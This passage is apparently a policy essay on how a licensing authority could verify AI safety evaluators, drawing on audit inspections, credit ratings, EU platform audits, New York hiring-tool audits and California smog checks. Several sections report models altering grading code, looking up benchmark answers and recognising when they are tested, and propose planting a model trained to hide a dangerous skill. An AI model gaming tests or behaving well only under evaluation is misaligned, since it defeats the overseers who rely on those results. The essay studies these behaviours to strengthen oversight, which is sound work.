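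The 14 cases also have to differ from one another. If they all require the same technique, an evaluator that lacks it will miss every one, and the authority will learn little more than it would from a single case.

### What PCAOB inspections achieved

Most of the evidence on checking evaluators comes from the PCAOB. It inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Its inspectors mainly review records. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that they often have only the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures. They can't go directly to the company's managers or books.

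Researchers struggle to measure the effect of these inspections because every auditor of an American listed company is subject to them, which leaves no comparison group. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors abroad instead. Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States, and the PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors, but some governments refused to allow it. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls than those that were not, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, so a lasting difference between countries is an unlikely explanation. The improvement appeared even where a local regulator already supervised the auditors.

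*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox 2015, a draft of a paper published in 2017) studies auditors in the United States, who must state whether a client's internal controls, the checks it runs on its own accounts, have any serious weakness. Auditors reported such weaknesses less often between 2005 and 2009, and regulators suspected that auditors weren't looking properly. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal controls.

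DeFond and Lennox compared each audit firm's reports before and after inspectors criticised the firm. The chance that an auditor would fault a client's controls rose from 2.0% when inspectors had found faults at a relatively low rate (the 10th percentile) to 5.2% when they had found them at a relatively high rate (the 90th percentile).

Several findings suggest that criticised auditors were not simply failing more clients to protect themselves. The extra adverse reports went to companies whose accounts did contain material errors. Audit fees also rose, at least at the large audit firms that are inspected every year, which suggests that auditors were doing more work. Inspectors had criticised how auditors tested the controls, never the verdicts themselves, so a firm couldn't satisfy them just by issuing more adverse reports.

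*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) studied investors instead. Inspections began at different times for different audit firms. A company's share price responded more strongly to surprises in its earnings once its auditor came under the new regime. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, although that doesn't prove the figures had improved.

None of this research is experimental, but the agreement between such different comparisons is fairly convincing evidence that inspections improved auditing, even though inspectors mostly read files. But auditors had good reasons to care about the results. DeFond and Lennox point out that a bad inspection harms an auditor's pay and chances of promotion, and that the PCAOB can punish both individuals and firms.

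### What the deficiency rates leave out

The PCAOB calls an audit deficient if the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Its latest inspection results for the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026, and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares them with those of the two previous years.

| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
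|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| *These four combined* | *26%* | *20%* | *8%* |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These percentages are not the share of all audits that fall short, because inspectors mostly pick audits that seem risky. At each of the four largest firms in 2025, they picked 48 audits for that reason, 12 at random and four for a special team that studies particular topics. The KPMG report breaks down its deficient audits by how inspectors chose them, as do the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026).

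Across the four reports, 19 of the 192 risky audits (10%) were deficient, compared with only one of the other 64. The published rate of 8% therefore probably overstates how common deficient audits are at these firms. But only 48 audits were picked at random, and although at most one of them was deficient, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Deliberate selection also makes it hard to compare firms or years. If 5% of a firm's audits are deficient but 20% of its riskiest ones are, inspectors who get better at spotting risk will report a rising deficiency rate even if the quality of the firm's work doesn't change. The PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable over time or between firms.

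The sudden improvement in 2025 shows why this matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that if earlier trends had continued, the combined rate for the four largest firms would have been 14% to 17%. EY credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that a regulator under political pressure may have become more lenient, but describes this as speculation.

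A change in the risky audits that inspectors picked can't fully explain the fall in deficiencies. Among audits chosen in other ways, the number found deficient also fell, from 12 of 59 in 2023 to five of 63 in 2024 and one of 64 in 2025. But either better auditing or softer inspection could produce that pattern. A regulator could tell which by slipping a few old files with agreed faults into each year's inspections and checking whether its own inspectors still caught them.

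A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors found 31% of 4,668 audits deficient between 2009 and 2022, but only 37 of the 4,668 led to a major correction of the accounts. These figures come from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, and are cited in an article from NACD, an association of company directors. They are less reassuring than the industry takes them to be, because inspectors who can't examine a company's books will often be unable to tell whether its accounts are wrong. Similarly, an authority that only read AI evaluators' records could show that a test was too shallow to support a pass, but not whether the model was dangerous.

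### The leaked inspection lists

KPMG had been doing worse than its competitors in PCAOB inspections when it hired one of the regulator's inspectors in 2015. He brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Contacts at the PCAOB, one of whom was hoping for a job at KPMG, supplied more lists over the next two years. KPMG staff reviewed the listed audits and improved the files before the inspectors arrived.

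The scheme ended in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm dismissed the staff involved, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating in internal training exams.

If a firm learns which of its audits are in the sample, it can hide a few bad ones. More seriously, inspectors can no longer use good results from the sample to judge the work they didn't check.

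Firms can get some of the same advantage without stealing anything. Large audit firms also inspect their own audits, and Aobdia reports in *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality* that partners could often predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits it would cover. Their teams concentrated on that audit. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that the teams returned to their earlier level of effort after receiving a good rating.

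An AI authority would find it especially hard to hide which reports it will check. If four developers each receive two reports a year, there are only eight to choose from, and every evaluator can assume that someone will check its report. The authority should therefore keep secret which results within a report it will check. It could require the evaluator to hand over a sealed copy of all its records on the day it submits the report, and pick the results only afterwards, so that there is no list to steal while the evaluator can still change its files. The developer shouldn't know the selection in advance either, because it could quietly fix the weaknesses that the second team was about to look for.

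People who know how an authority chooses its samples should also have to wait before working for an evaluator or a developer. The KPMG case suggests the need for this, since one official moved from the regulator to the firm and a second hoped to.

### Who would carry out a re-test

Under section 5(h) of the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or order a licensed IVO to prepare one. The purpose may be to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", to check whether a developer has made the corrections an IVO recommended, or to follow up on a significant change in risk, such as after a serious safety incident.

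The Under Secretary could review records without an order, because other parts of section 5 require developers and IVOs to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years and to show them to the Under Secretary on request. Known-answer cases would be harder to require under section 5(h), which is about assessing real developers, so the Under Secretary might have to make them a condition of holding a licence.

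Section 5(h) doesn't require the second assessment to come from a different IVO, so an evaluator could end up checking its own work. If the Under Secretary orders the developer to obtain the assessment, the developer would presumably choose and pay the second evaluator, as it did the first. The power to order an IVO directly looks more useful, since the Under Secretary could try to name one with no connection to the original report. But the section doesn't specify how that IVO would be paid.

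A rival IVO would have the skills and security arrangements to start quickly. But it would also have a reason to be lenient, because few developers would want to hire the evaluator that had just shown their model to be more dangerous than they had claimed. As with rotation, rivals that expect to check each other's work also have a reason to go easy on each other.

University teams, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, would depend less on developers for income, although many AI researchers receive industry grants or hope to work for a developer. Few universities have enough computing power or can protect an unreleased model from foreign spies. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. It could also employ permanent re-testers who never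 sell evaluations to developers, but it would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

The licensing authority should choose the re-tester and pay it from a common fund. Otherwise the re-test will be subject to the same pressures as the original evaluation.

### Repeating a test on an AI model

By the time a second team repeats a test, the developer may have changed the model, along with the safety filters and hidden instructions around it. A test of the new version can't show whether the first evaluator was wrong about the old one.

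Developers would therefore have to preserve a working copy of the entire system the evaluator tested. The copy should probably stay on the developer's own secure computers, since each additional copy of a powerful model is another that could be stolen. The evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the files so the developer couldn't later substitute a safer version. The record-keeping rule in the FRONTIER Act covers reports and their supporting materials but doesn't mention the model.

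Results also depend on the tools a model can use during a test. NIST, the US standards agency, described several examples in 2025. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked one website. METR saw models raise their scores by altering the code that graded them. Two evaluators could therefore reach different results without either being lenient, because one had left a website open or a loophole unfixed.

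The budget can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. An evaluator whose budget allows ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while a second team with 200 attempts has a 98% chance. If the first team misses the danger, the second will nearly always find it, even if both are honest and equally skilled. The second team may also know techniques discovered after the first team did its work.

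Before accusing an evaluator of leniency, the authority has to work out what a competent evaluator could have found with the time, money and methods then available. This is much easier if its rules set a minimum number of attempts and require evaluators to log how many they made. An evaluator that met the minimum has a good defence. But if 200 attempts reveal a danger that ten could not, the authority should raise the minimum even if it clears the evaluator.

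Repeating a test is least helpful when the model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass both the original test and the repeat, and their agreement would create false confidence.

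The second team should therefore repeat the original test and also vary the setting. For instance, it could build tasks from real users' requests or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test. An authority could also train a model to hide a dangerous skill only when it thinks it is being tested, then include that model among its known-answer cases to find out which evaluators can detect this behaviour.

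## Publishing evaluations and evaluators' records

A licensing authority can re-test only a sample of evaluators' work. If evaluators' reports are public, academics, journalists and rival evaluators may check some of the rest for free. But a published report puts pressure on an evaluator only if someone reads it, can tell whether the work is good, and can act on that judgment.

The public could see four different things, and each depends on a different reader.

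| Published item | Who has to read it | What that reader must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation report | People who could have run the tests themselves | Get the authority to order a re-test, or persuade customers to avoid the model |
| The evaluator's ties and fees | The authority, and journalists who can find ties it missed | Disqualify the evaluator |
| The name of the person responsible | The authority, future employers and future clients | Bar that person, or refuse to hire them |
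| The evaluator's record of being right | Whoever chooses the evaluator | Choose a different one |

The last row presents a problem for AI. As long as developers choose their own evaluators, a developer that wants an easy evaluation can use published records to avoid the strict ones. Publishing records rewards accurate evaluators only if whoever chooses them wants accuracy, as an authority that assigns evaluators might.

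### Ties and fees

In spring 2001, under a new SEC rule, Enron told its shareholders that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other work than for auditing. This conflict of interest was public months before Enron collapsed that December, but the law allowed it, and shareholders rarely vote out an auditor while reported profits look healthy.

Disclosing a conflict can even make advice worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 on average if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate. Professional evaluators have more to lose than these volunteers, so the effect may not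 carry over to them.

Disclosure is more useful when it helps enforce a rule. Uuk (2026) reports in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the EU's medicines and food safety agencies publish their experts' interests, and that the medicines agency also restricts experts who have worked for drug companies within the previous three years. An outsider who spots an undeclared job can therefore get an expert removed. The European Commission's March 2026 draft rules for evaluating AI models didn't require experts to declare conflicts of interest. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants public declarations that cover three years and include research funding and access to computing power.

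The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires rules on how IVOs report their funding but doesn't require anyone to publish those reports. An IVO's own report needs only a signed statement that it has no conflict of interest, while the unlicensed yearly auditor must list its staff and any conflicts they have. The public could therefore know more about that auditor than about the IVO.

### Naming the person responsible

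Britain required the partner leading an audit to sign the report in their own name for financial years starting from April 2008. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that audits seemed to improve afterwards. Companies relied less on unusual estimates in calculating their profits, fewer only just met an earnings target, and auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees also rose.

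The signature rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Carcello and Li therefore compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results still generally supported the rule. But the crisis affected countries differently, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of the rule from those of the crisis.

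Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the lead partner on a form that the PCAOB publishes. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared companies newly affected by the rule with several groups that weren't, including one that had published its accounts just before the rule took effect (Virginia Tech, *Sarah Stein's Research Casts Doubt on Value of PCAOB Regulation*). Any immediate effect on audit quality or fees appeared only for some measures, comparison groups or kinds of company. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019), however, found better audits and higher fees in the first year. The comparison groups in *What's in a Name?* make its result more convincing, because auditing could have changed that year for other reasons.

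The American result may have been weak because the people who could punish a partner, at the firm and the PCAOB, already knew who had led each audit. Investors learned something new but apparently had little use for it. Early studies found no significant market reaction when the names came out, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). Another possible explanation for the difference between Britain and America is that signing a report feels more personal than being named on a separate form. This seems less likely because the Netherlands also introduced a signature, and *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues) detected no substantial change there.

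Naming people may also have drawbacks. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a theoretical model in which a firm may give partners less suitable clients to keep them from advancing their careers, even if audits suffer. A small AI evaluator would have similar worries about developers poaching its best people. Publishing names would also let every developer, not only the client, see who wrote a hostile report.

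The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary the lead assessor's name, which is probably enough. The public might not see the name, because the bill lets developers remove personal information from the published copy.

### Track records

Credit rating agencies have long had to show how their ratings turned out. Under SEC rules, each registered agency looks back at everything it had rated as of one, three and ten years earlier and publishes the share in each grade that has since defaulted, moved to another grade or repaid. In 2014 the SEC standardised this calculation and made agencies publish fuller histories of individual ratings, so that outsiders could measure the ratings' performance themselves. An agency may wait 12 months before publishing a rating change if the issuer paid for the rating, and 24 months if it didn't.

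Suppose 2% of the companies one credit rating agency graded BBB defaulted within three years, compared with 4% of those another agency graded BBB. If both agencies rate similar companies, the second probably gives that grade too easily.

Investors can see this, but issuers usually choose the agency. S&P was already publishing default statistics when it lost business in commercial mortgage securities, and Baghai and Becker found that it regained some of that business after easing its standards. In a 2015 settlement, the SEC found that S&P had also rated some of these securities using a more lenient calculation than the one it described in public. The SEC could establish this because it had the power to demand S&P's files, while investors had to rely on what S&P published.

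Pressure to protect its reputation can also make an evaluator too harsh. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares corporate bond ratings before and after the 2010 law, which increased rating agencies' legal risks and the SEC's oversight of them. After the law passed, ratings fell but became no more accurate. Agencies gave more low ratings to companies that didn't go on to default, and their downgrades gave investors less information. These effects were stronger where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect.

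Dodd–Frank changed many things at once, and the SEC's most detailed disclosure rules came later, so the study isn't a direct test of published records. But it suggests that an AI evaluator's record should count false alarms as well as missed dangers. If the record counted only missed dangers, the evaluator could protect itself by calling every model dangerous.

### Europe's published audits

The large platforms and search engines covered by the EU's Digital Services Act must publish their yearly audits, their own assessment of the risks they create, and a reply to the auditor's recommendations. The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* sets out these duties.

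Nineteen companies published their first audits in late 2024. Only one auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that its client, X, had failed to assess and reduce risks to society as the law required. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X publicly refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission was still investigating them. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on any duty under investigation.

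BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, the auditors of 17 of the first 19 companies. As a result, readers get no verdict on the duties most in doubt. The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear the Commission will later contradict them.

Because the reports were public, outsiders noticed the change of auditor within weeks but could do nothing about it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, while it continued to investigate the risk failures.

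The details published in audits have been more useful than the verdicts. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found in an appendix to Facebook's audit that EY had agreed not to give opinions on what the law meant, and that Facebook's managers had supplied the definitions. They took "timely" handling of a complaint to mean within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content to mean being caught seven times in a year. Without these details, readers would not have known that EY was often checking Facebook against standards the company had set itself.

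Verdicts by different auditors were also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how eight platforms let influencers label paid posts. Auditors judged all eight compliant, although they interpreted the duty differently and some tested compliance more thoroughly than others.

Summary figures can mislead. The law makes the overall verdict negative if a platform fails even one duty. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in the second year, 19 platforms got a negative verdict, one got a positive verdict and one got a positive verdict with comments. Counting duties separately gives a very different picture. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, reports in its *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. Its percentages for positive, positive with comments and negative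 add up to 100, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If so, X's failures dropped out of the count when BDO declined to judge them, which improved the figures.

Few people have time to work all this out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the latest reports as lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and cite the relevant page. This makes reading them much less work, but it can't recover evidence that an auditor left out. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 first-year audits and found significant problems in how auditors had verified the platforms' transparency data.

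### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies almost entirely on publication. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and sex bias, and to post a summary of the results online. The law sets no pass mark. Its supporters expected applicants and discrimination lawyers to react to bad results.

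For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

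The audits that employers did post looked good. They divided the rate at which the software favoured each group by the rate for the group it favoured most. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators generally suspect discrimination below 0.8, and only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

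These employers had a good reason to keep quiet, since a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Others stopped using the software in New York, as one company told Wright and colleagues and *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Many were poor evidence either way. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and some auditors had tested a tool on invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Employers often erased earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues want the enforcing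 agency to keep every audit permanently in one place and in a standard format.

Published audits also need competent reviewers. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department hadn't consulted the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints and had told the city council that it received few. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline and found that 75% of complaints about hiring software never reached the department.

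The FRONTIER Act avoids New York's worst mistake. Its revenue and spending thresholds make it fairly clear who needs an IVO, and a developer can't withhold an unfavorable report because the IVO sends it directly to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary's staff would still need the skill to find 17 problems rather than one.

### What the FRONTIER Act would publish

Under section 5(j) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer has 30 days after receiving an IVO's report to post two things on its website: a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Section 5(m) allows redactions only where they are reasonably necessary to protect:

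- trade secrets
- cybersecurity
- the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms"
- public safety
- national security
- personal information and privacy.

The developer must describe and justify whatever it removes. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can trigger a review if they think the developer removed too much. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full report. A developer that breaks the publication rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

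These rules are fairly strong, but the exception for "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worrying. An IVO's report is largely about whether those mechanisms work, so a developer could try to use the exception to justify removing most of the unfavorable findings. A researcher who suspects this can't request a review and would have to persuade one of the officials to do so.

The developer also writes the summary, which is all that most people will read. Section 5 penalises a developer for misleading the Under Secretary in its formal reply to an IVO, but it has no matching penalty for a misleading public summary.

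Another gap is that the duty to publish covers only regular reports, not the supplementary ones in which an IVO revises an earlier finding. A favourable report could therefore stay on a developer's website for months after the IVO had withdrawn its main conclusion. The developer can also keep its reply to the IVO's recommendations private, whereas X had to refuse FTI's recommendations in public.

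When records aren't published, the usual alternative is to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency can already withhold trade secrets and classified information. Section 5(r) of the bill would exempt IVOs' reports, summaries and supporting materials from the Act completely, including pages with nothing sensitive in them.

A right to request documents can be useful even when enforcing it is slow, as a European case shows. The European Commission refused a request for a social media platform's 2023 risk assessment, and the requester complained in September 2024. The European Ombudsman (2026) found that the Commission had acted improperly. An American in the same position would have no similar claim under section 5(r).

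Anthropic wants evaluators to publish reviews in which they would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise write what they liked, including criticism of how the developer treated them. They would also assess in each review whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether the redactions hid anything important.

That last point is the main advantage of Anthropic's proposal over the FRONTIER Act. An outsider can't judge a blacked-out paragraph, but an evaluator that has read it can warn that the public version is misleading. The weakness is that the evaluator may want the developer to hire it again, which gives it a reason to avoid criticizing the developer, especially in public. The proposal would therefore work best if someone other than the developer assigned and paid the evaluator.

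### What can be public despite the need for secrecy

Security is the best reason to keep parts of an evaluation secret. If an evaluator gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the prompts that worked are also a hazard. The evaluator could publish that it succeeded in three of 200 attempts and leave out the prompts. If the developer can fix the weakness, the evaluator could publish the method afterwards, though some biological details should never be made public. Software security researchers often delay publication in this way, giving a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it.

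Test questions also need protection because, once they are public, a developer can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, making the test results unreliable. An authority could still let other licensed evaluators inspect the questions in private.

Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the conclusions. A competitor might learn something from a description of a model's design, but not much from the fact that an evaluator had nine days or that the developer refused to show it the model's internal reasoning.

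The argument that publication discourages candour is harder to settle. Engineers may speak more freely if their words won't be published, and an evaluator may soften a public report that could hurt its client's share price. The PCAOB compromises by publishing the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of an audit firm's general quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem. It first published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms in October 2011, from a report on Deloitte dated May 2008. Developers would release several generations of AI models during a three-year delay, so an AI authority would need a deadline of weeks or a few months.

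Much of what a sceptical reader needs is not dangerous at all. An authority could require every public report to include:

- the exact version of the model and the dates of the tests
- the number of staff, days and attempts behind each main conclusion
- any access that the developer refused or limited
- the evaluator's confidence in its verdict, and what would change it
- the fee, the evaluator's other income from AI developers and its staff's financial ties
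- any earlier conclusion that the evaluator has withdrawn
- any change of evaluator since the last report, with an explanation from both sides.

The authority should keep these reports in its own permanent archive, because developers' websites change. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each full report on the day it arrives. If the secret parts came out years later, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered them.

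The bill's exemption from information requests would let the Under Secretary refuse to hand over an IVO's report, but it wouldn't by itself forbid publishing statistics about IVOs. For each IVO, the Under Secretary could list how many results other teams had re-tested, how many of those were confirmed, and how often the IVO had missed a planted failure or raised a false alarm. Developers that choose their own evaluator could use the list to pick a lenient one, so it would be safer to publish it once they no longer choose.

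## Measuring whether an evaluator is too lenient

An evaluator may pass 95% of the models it tests because it is lenient or because its clients build safer models than other developers do, and the pass rate can't show which.

Comparing evaluators' failure rates can mislead when they test different cases, as vehicle testing in California illustrates. Licensed private garages test most cars' emissions, while official referees handle disputed and unusual cases. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025) shows that referees failed 72% of the cars they put through the standard test for newer vehicles, compared with 8% for all stations combined. Most of that difference must come from the cars, because few people with a sound car need a referee.

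An authority can judge an evaluator fairly by comparing the number of cases the evaluator failed with the number expected for a similar mix of cases, or by comparing its verdicts with what someone else found later. California scores its garages both ways. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, checks private hospital accreditors by having someone else inspect a sample of the same hospitals.

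### Counting expected failures

For each case, the authority estimates *r*, the share of similar cases that fail when other evaluators judge them. Adding these shares gives *E*, the number of failures to expect:

*E* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

The authority then divides *O*, the number of cases the evaluator failed, by *E*. A result near 1 is typical, and one far below 1 may indicate leniency.

In California in 2025, about 17% of cars from model year 2000 failed the standard test, compared with 4% of cars from 2017. A garage that tested 60 of the older cars and 40 of the newer ones should have failed about 12. If it failed seven, its ratio of actual to expected failures is 0.59, which looks lenient. A garage that failed seven out of 100 cars from 2017 has the same 93% pass rate, but its ratio is 1.67, which looks strict.

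Chance also affects the ratio. Suppose 25% of comparable AI evaluations end in a failure, and one evaluator has failed only one model out of 20. It should have failed about five, so its ratio is 0.2. If the cases are independent, the probability that an honest and competent evaluator would fail so few is:

0.75²⁰ + 20 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁹ ≈ 2.4%

This result is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because an authority that applies the same test to ten honest evaluators has about a 22% chance of flagging at least one of them. The authority also can't conclude that a flagged evaluator is 97.6% likely to be lenient. Suppose one evaluator in ten is lenient and misses half of the failures it should find. Such an evaluator would fail at most one of 20 cases about 27% of the time, and only about 55% of evaluators with a result this low would be lenient.

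| Comparable cases | Suspicious result | Chance for an honest evaluator | Chance for one that misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No failures | 32% | 59% |
| 20 | One failure or none | 2.4% | 27% |
| 65 | Ten failures or fewer | 4.5% | 82% |

The authority can learn almost nothing from four cases, even if the evaluator passes all of them. With 20, it would still overlook most lenient evaluators. It could avoid nearly all false accusations by flagging only evaluators that passed all 20 cases, but it would then catch just 7% of those that miss half of the cases that should fail. Only more cases would reduce both kinds of error.

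### How California scores its garages

In 2013, following a 2010 law, California launched STAR, a voluntary certificate for garages whose smog tests meet higher standards. The certificate is valuable because only STAR garages may certify "directed" vehicles, which include most cars from 1999 or earlier and the newer ones most likely to fail. According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026), 49% of garages had the certificate in 2025 and carried out 83% of all tests.

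STAR garages fail about 8.2% of cars on the standard test for newer vehicles, compared with 5.8% at other garages. This gap doesn't show that STAR garages are stricter, because the state sends them the cars most likely to fail.

The similar vehicle failure rate is California's version of the ratio *O*/*E*. Every quarter, it compares how often cars fail their first test at a garage with how often similar cars fail across the state. Under *Section 3340.1* of the California Code of Regulations, cars are similar only if they share at least a model year, make and engine size. The calculation also accounts for mileage, the time since the car last passed and how it did on its first test in the previous cycle.

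A garage must fail cars at no less than 50% of the expected rate. On one report card from the Bureau of Automotive Repair, the expected rate was 7.91%, so the minimum was 3.96%. One inspector had failed only 2.23% of cars, but according to a note, there was too little data to confirm the result statistically.

A garage can temporarily lose its certificate if it misses the standards in two consecutive quarters. Requiring two misses greatly reduces false alarms. If an honest garage had a 2.4% chance of missing them in any one quarter, and the quarters were independent, it would miss twice in a row only about 0.06% of the time. But if the formula is inaccurate for the kind of car a garage specialises in, the same error will recur every quarter.

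The second measure, the follow-up pass rate, is based on how the cars an inspector certified do in their next test. Most Californian cars need a test every two years, and the next one is often at a different garage. If the cars fail that test more often than expected, the inspector probably passed some that should have failed. The expected rate allows for mileage, the type of test, the time between tests and the car's first result in the earlier round of testing.

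Scores run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.50 is better than average. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR Program FAQ* explains that the score also depends on how many cars the inspector is judged on. Suppose an inspector's cars pass 94% of the time and similar cars pass 92% of the time. By a simple calculation, the confidence that this inspector is better than average is about 0.85 after 200 cars and 0.99 after 1,000. An inspector who scores 0.90 may therefore be no better than one who scores 0.75, and may just have been judged on more cars.

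For a garage to qualify under the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR Certification*, its inspectors who have a score generally need at least 0.40. The bureau can suspend the certificate of a garage that keeps an inspector who scores below 0.10. In 2025, 71% of the 5,306 garages with a score reached 0.40. Another 1,527 garages had too little history to be scored.

The drawback is that a garage may wait two years after improving its work to get a better score, and tests from more than three years ago can still count.

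### Do the scores find bad garages?

California can check the scores against independent roadside tests. Highway patrol officers stop cars at random, and state inspectors repeat much of the official test. In 2024 and 2025, about 14% of cars failed at the roadside within a year of their official test. Cars certified by garages with follow-up scores of at least 0.9 failed less often than those certified by low-scoring garages.

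In an earlier edition of the performance report, the spread was wider, and roadside failure rates ranged from 13% to 41% depending on the score. That edition used the latest scores instead of those in force when each garage tested the car. The 2026 edition corrected this, and the failure rates were considerably lower. The newer method tests the system more fairly, because a regulator has to act on the scores it has at the time.

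The STAR certificate itself appears to be much less informative. Reviewers at the University of California, Riverside pointed out that the average follow-up score was 0.479 for certified garages and 0.477 for the rest. The bureau replied that the sample contained relatively few uncertified garages. Having so few would make the difference less certain, but wouldn't explain why it was so small.

Owners can also refuse the roadside test, and close to 40% did. The bureau compared the two groups and judged that refusals hadn't seriously distorted the results. Despite the refusals, there is fairly good evidence that follow-up scores identify weak garages. The state has also used test data in discipline, and cases based on that data alone led to 1,356 licence revocations from 2016 to 2025.

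### How inspectors made themselves look strict

The minimum similar vehicle failure rate used to be 75%. To explain lowering it, the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2021) describes inspectors who recorded a failure and then immediately gave the same car a fraudulent pass. This raised the garage's failure rate, and the customer still left with a certificate.

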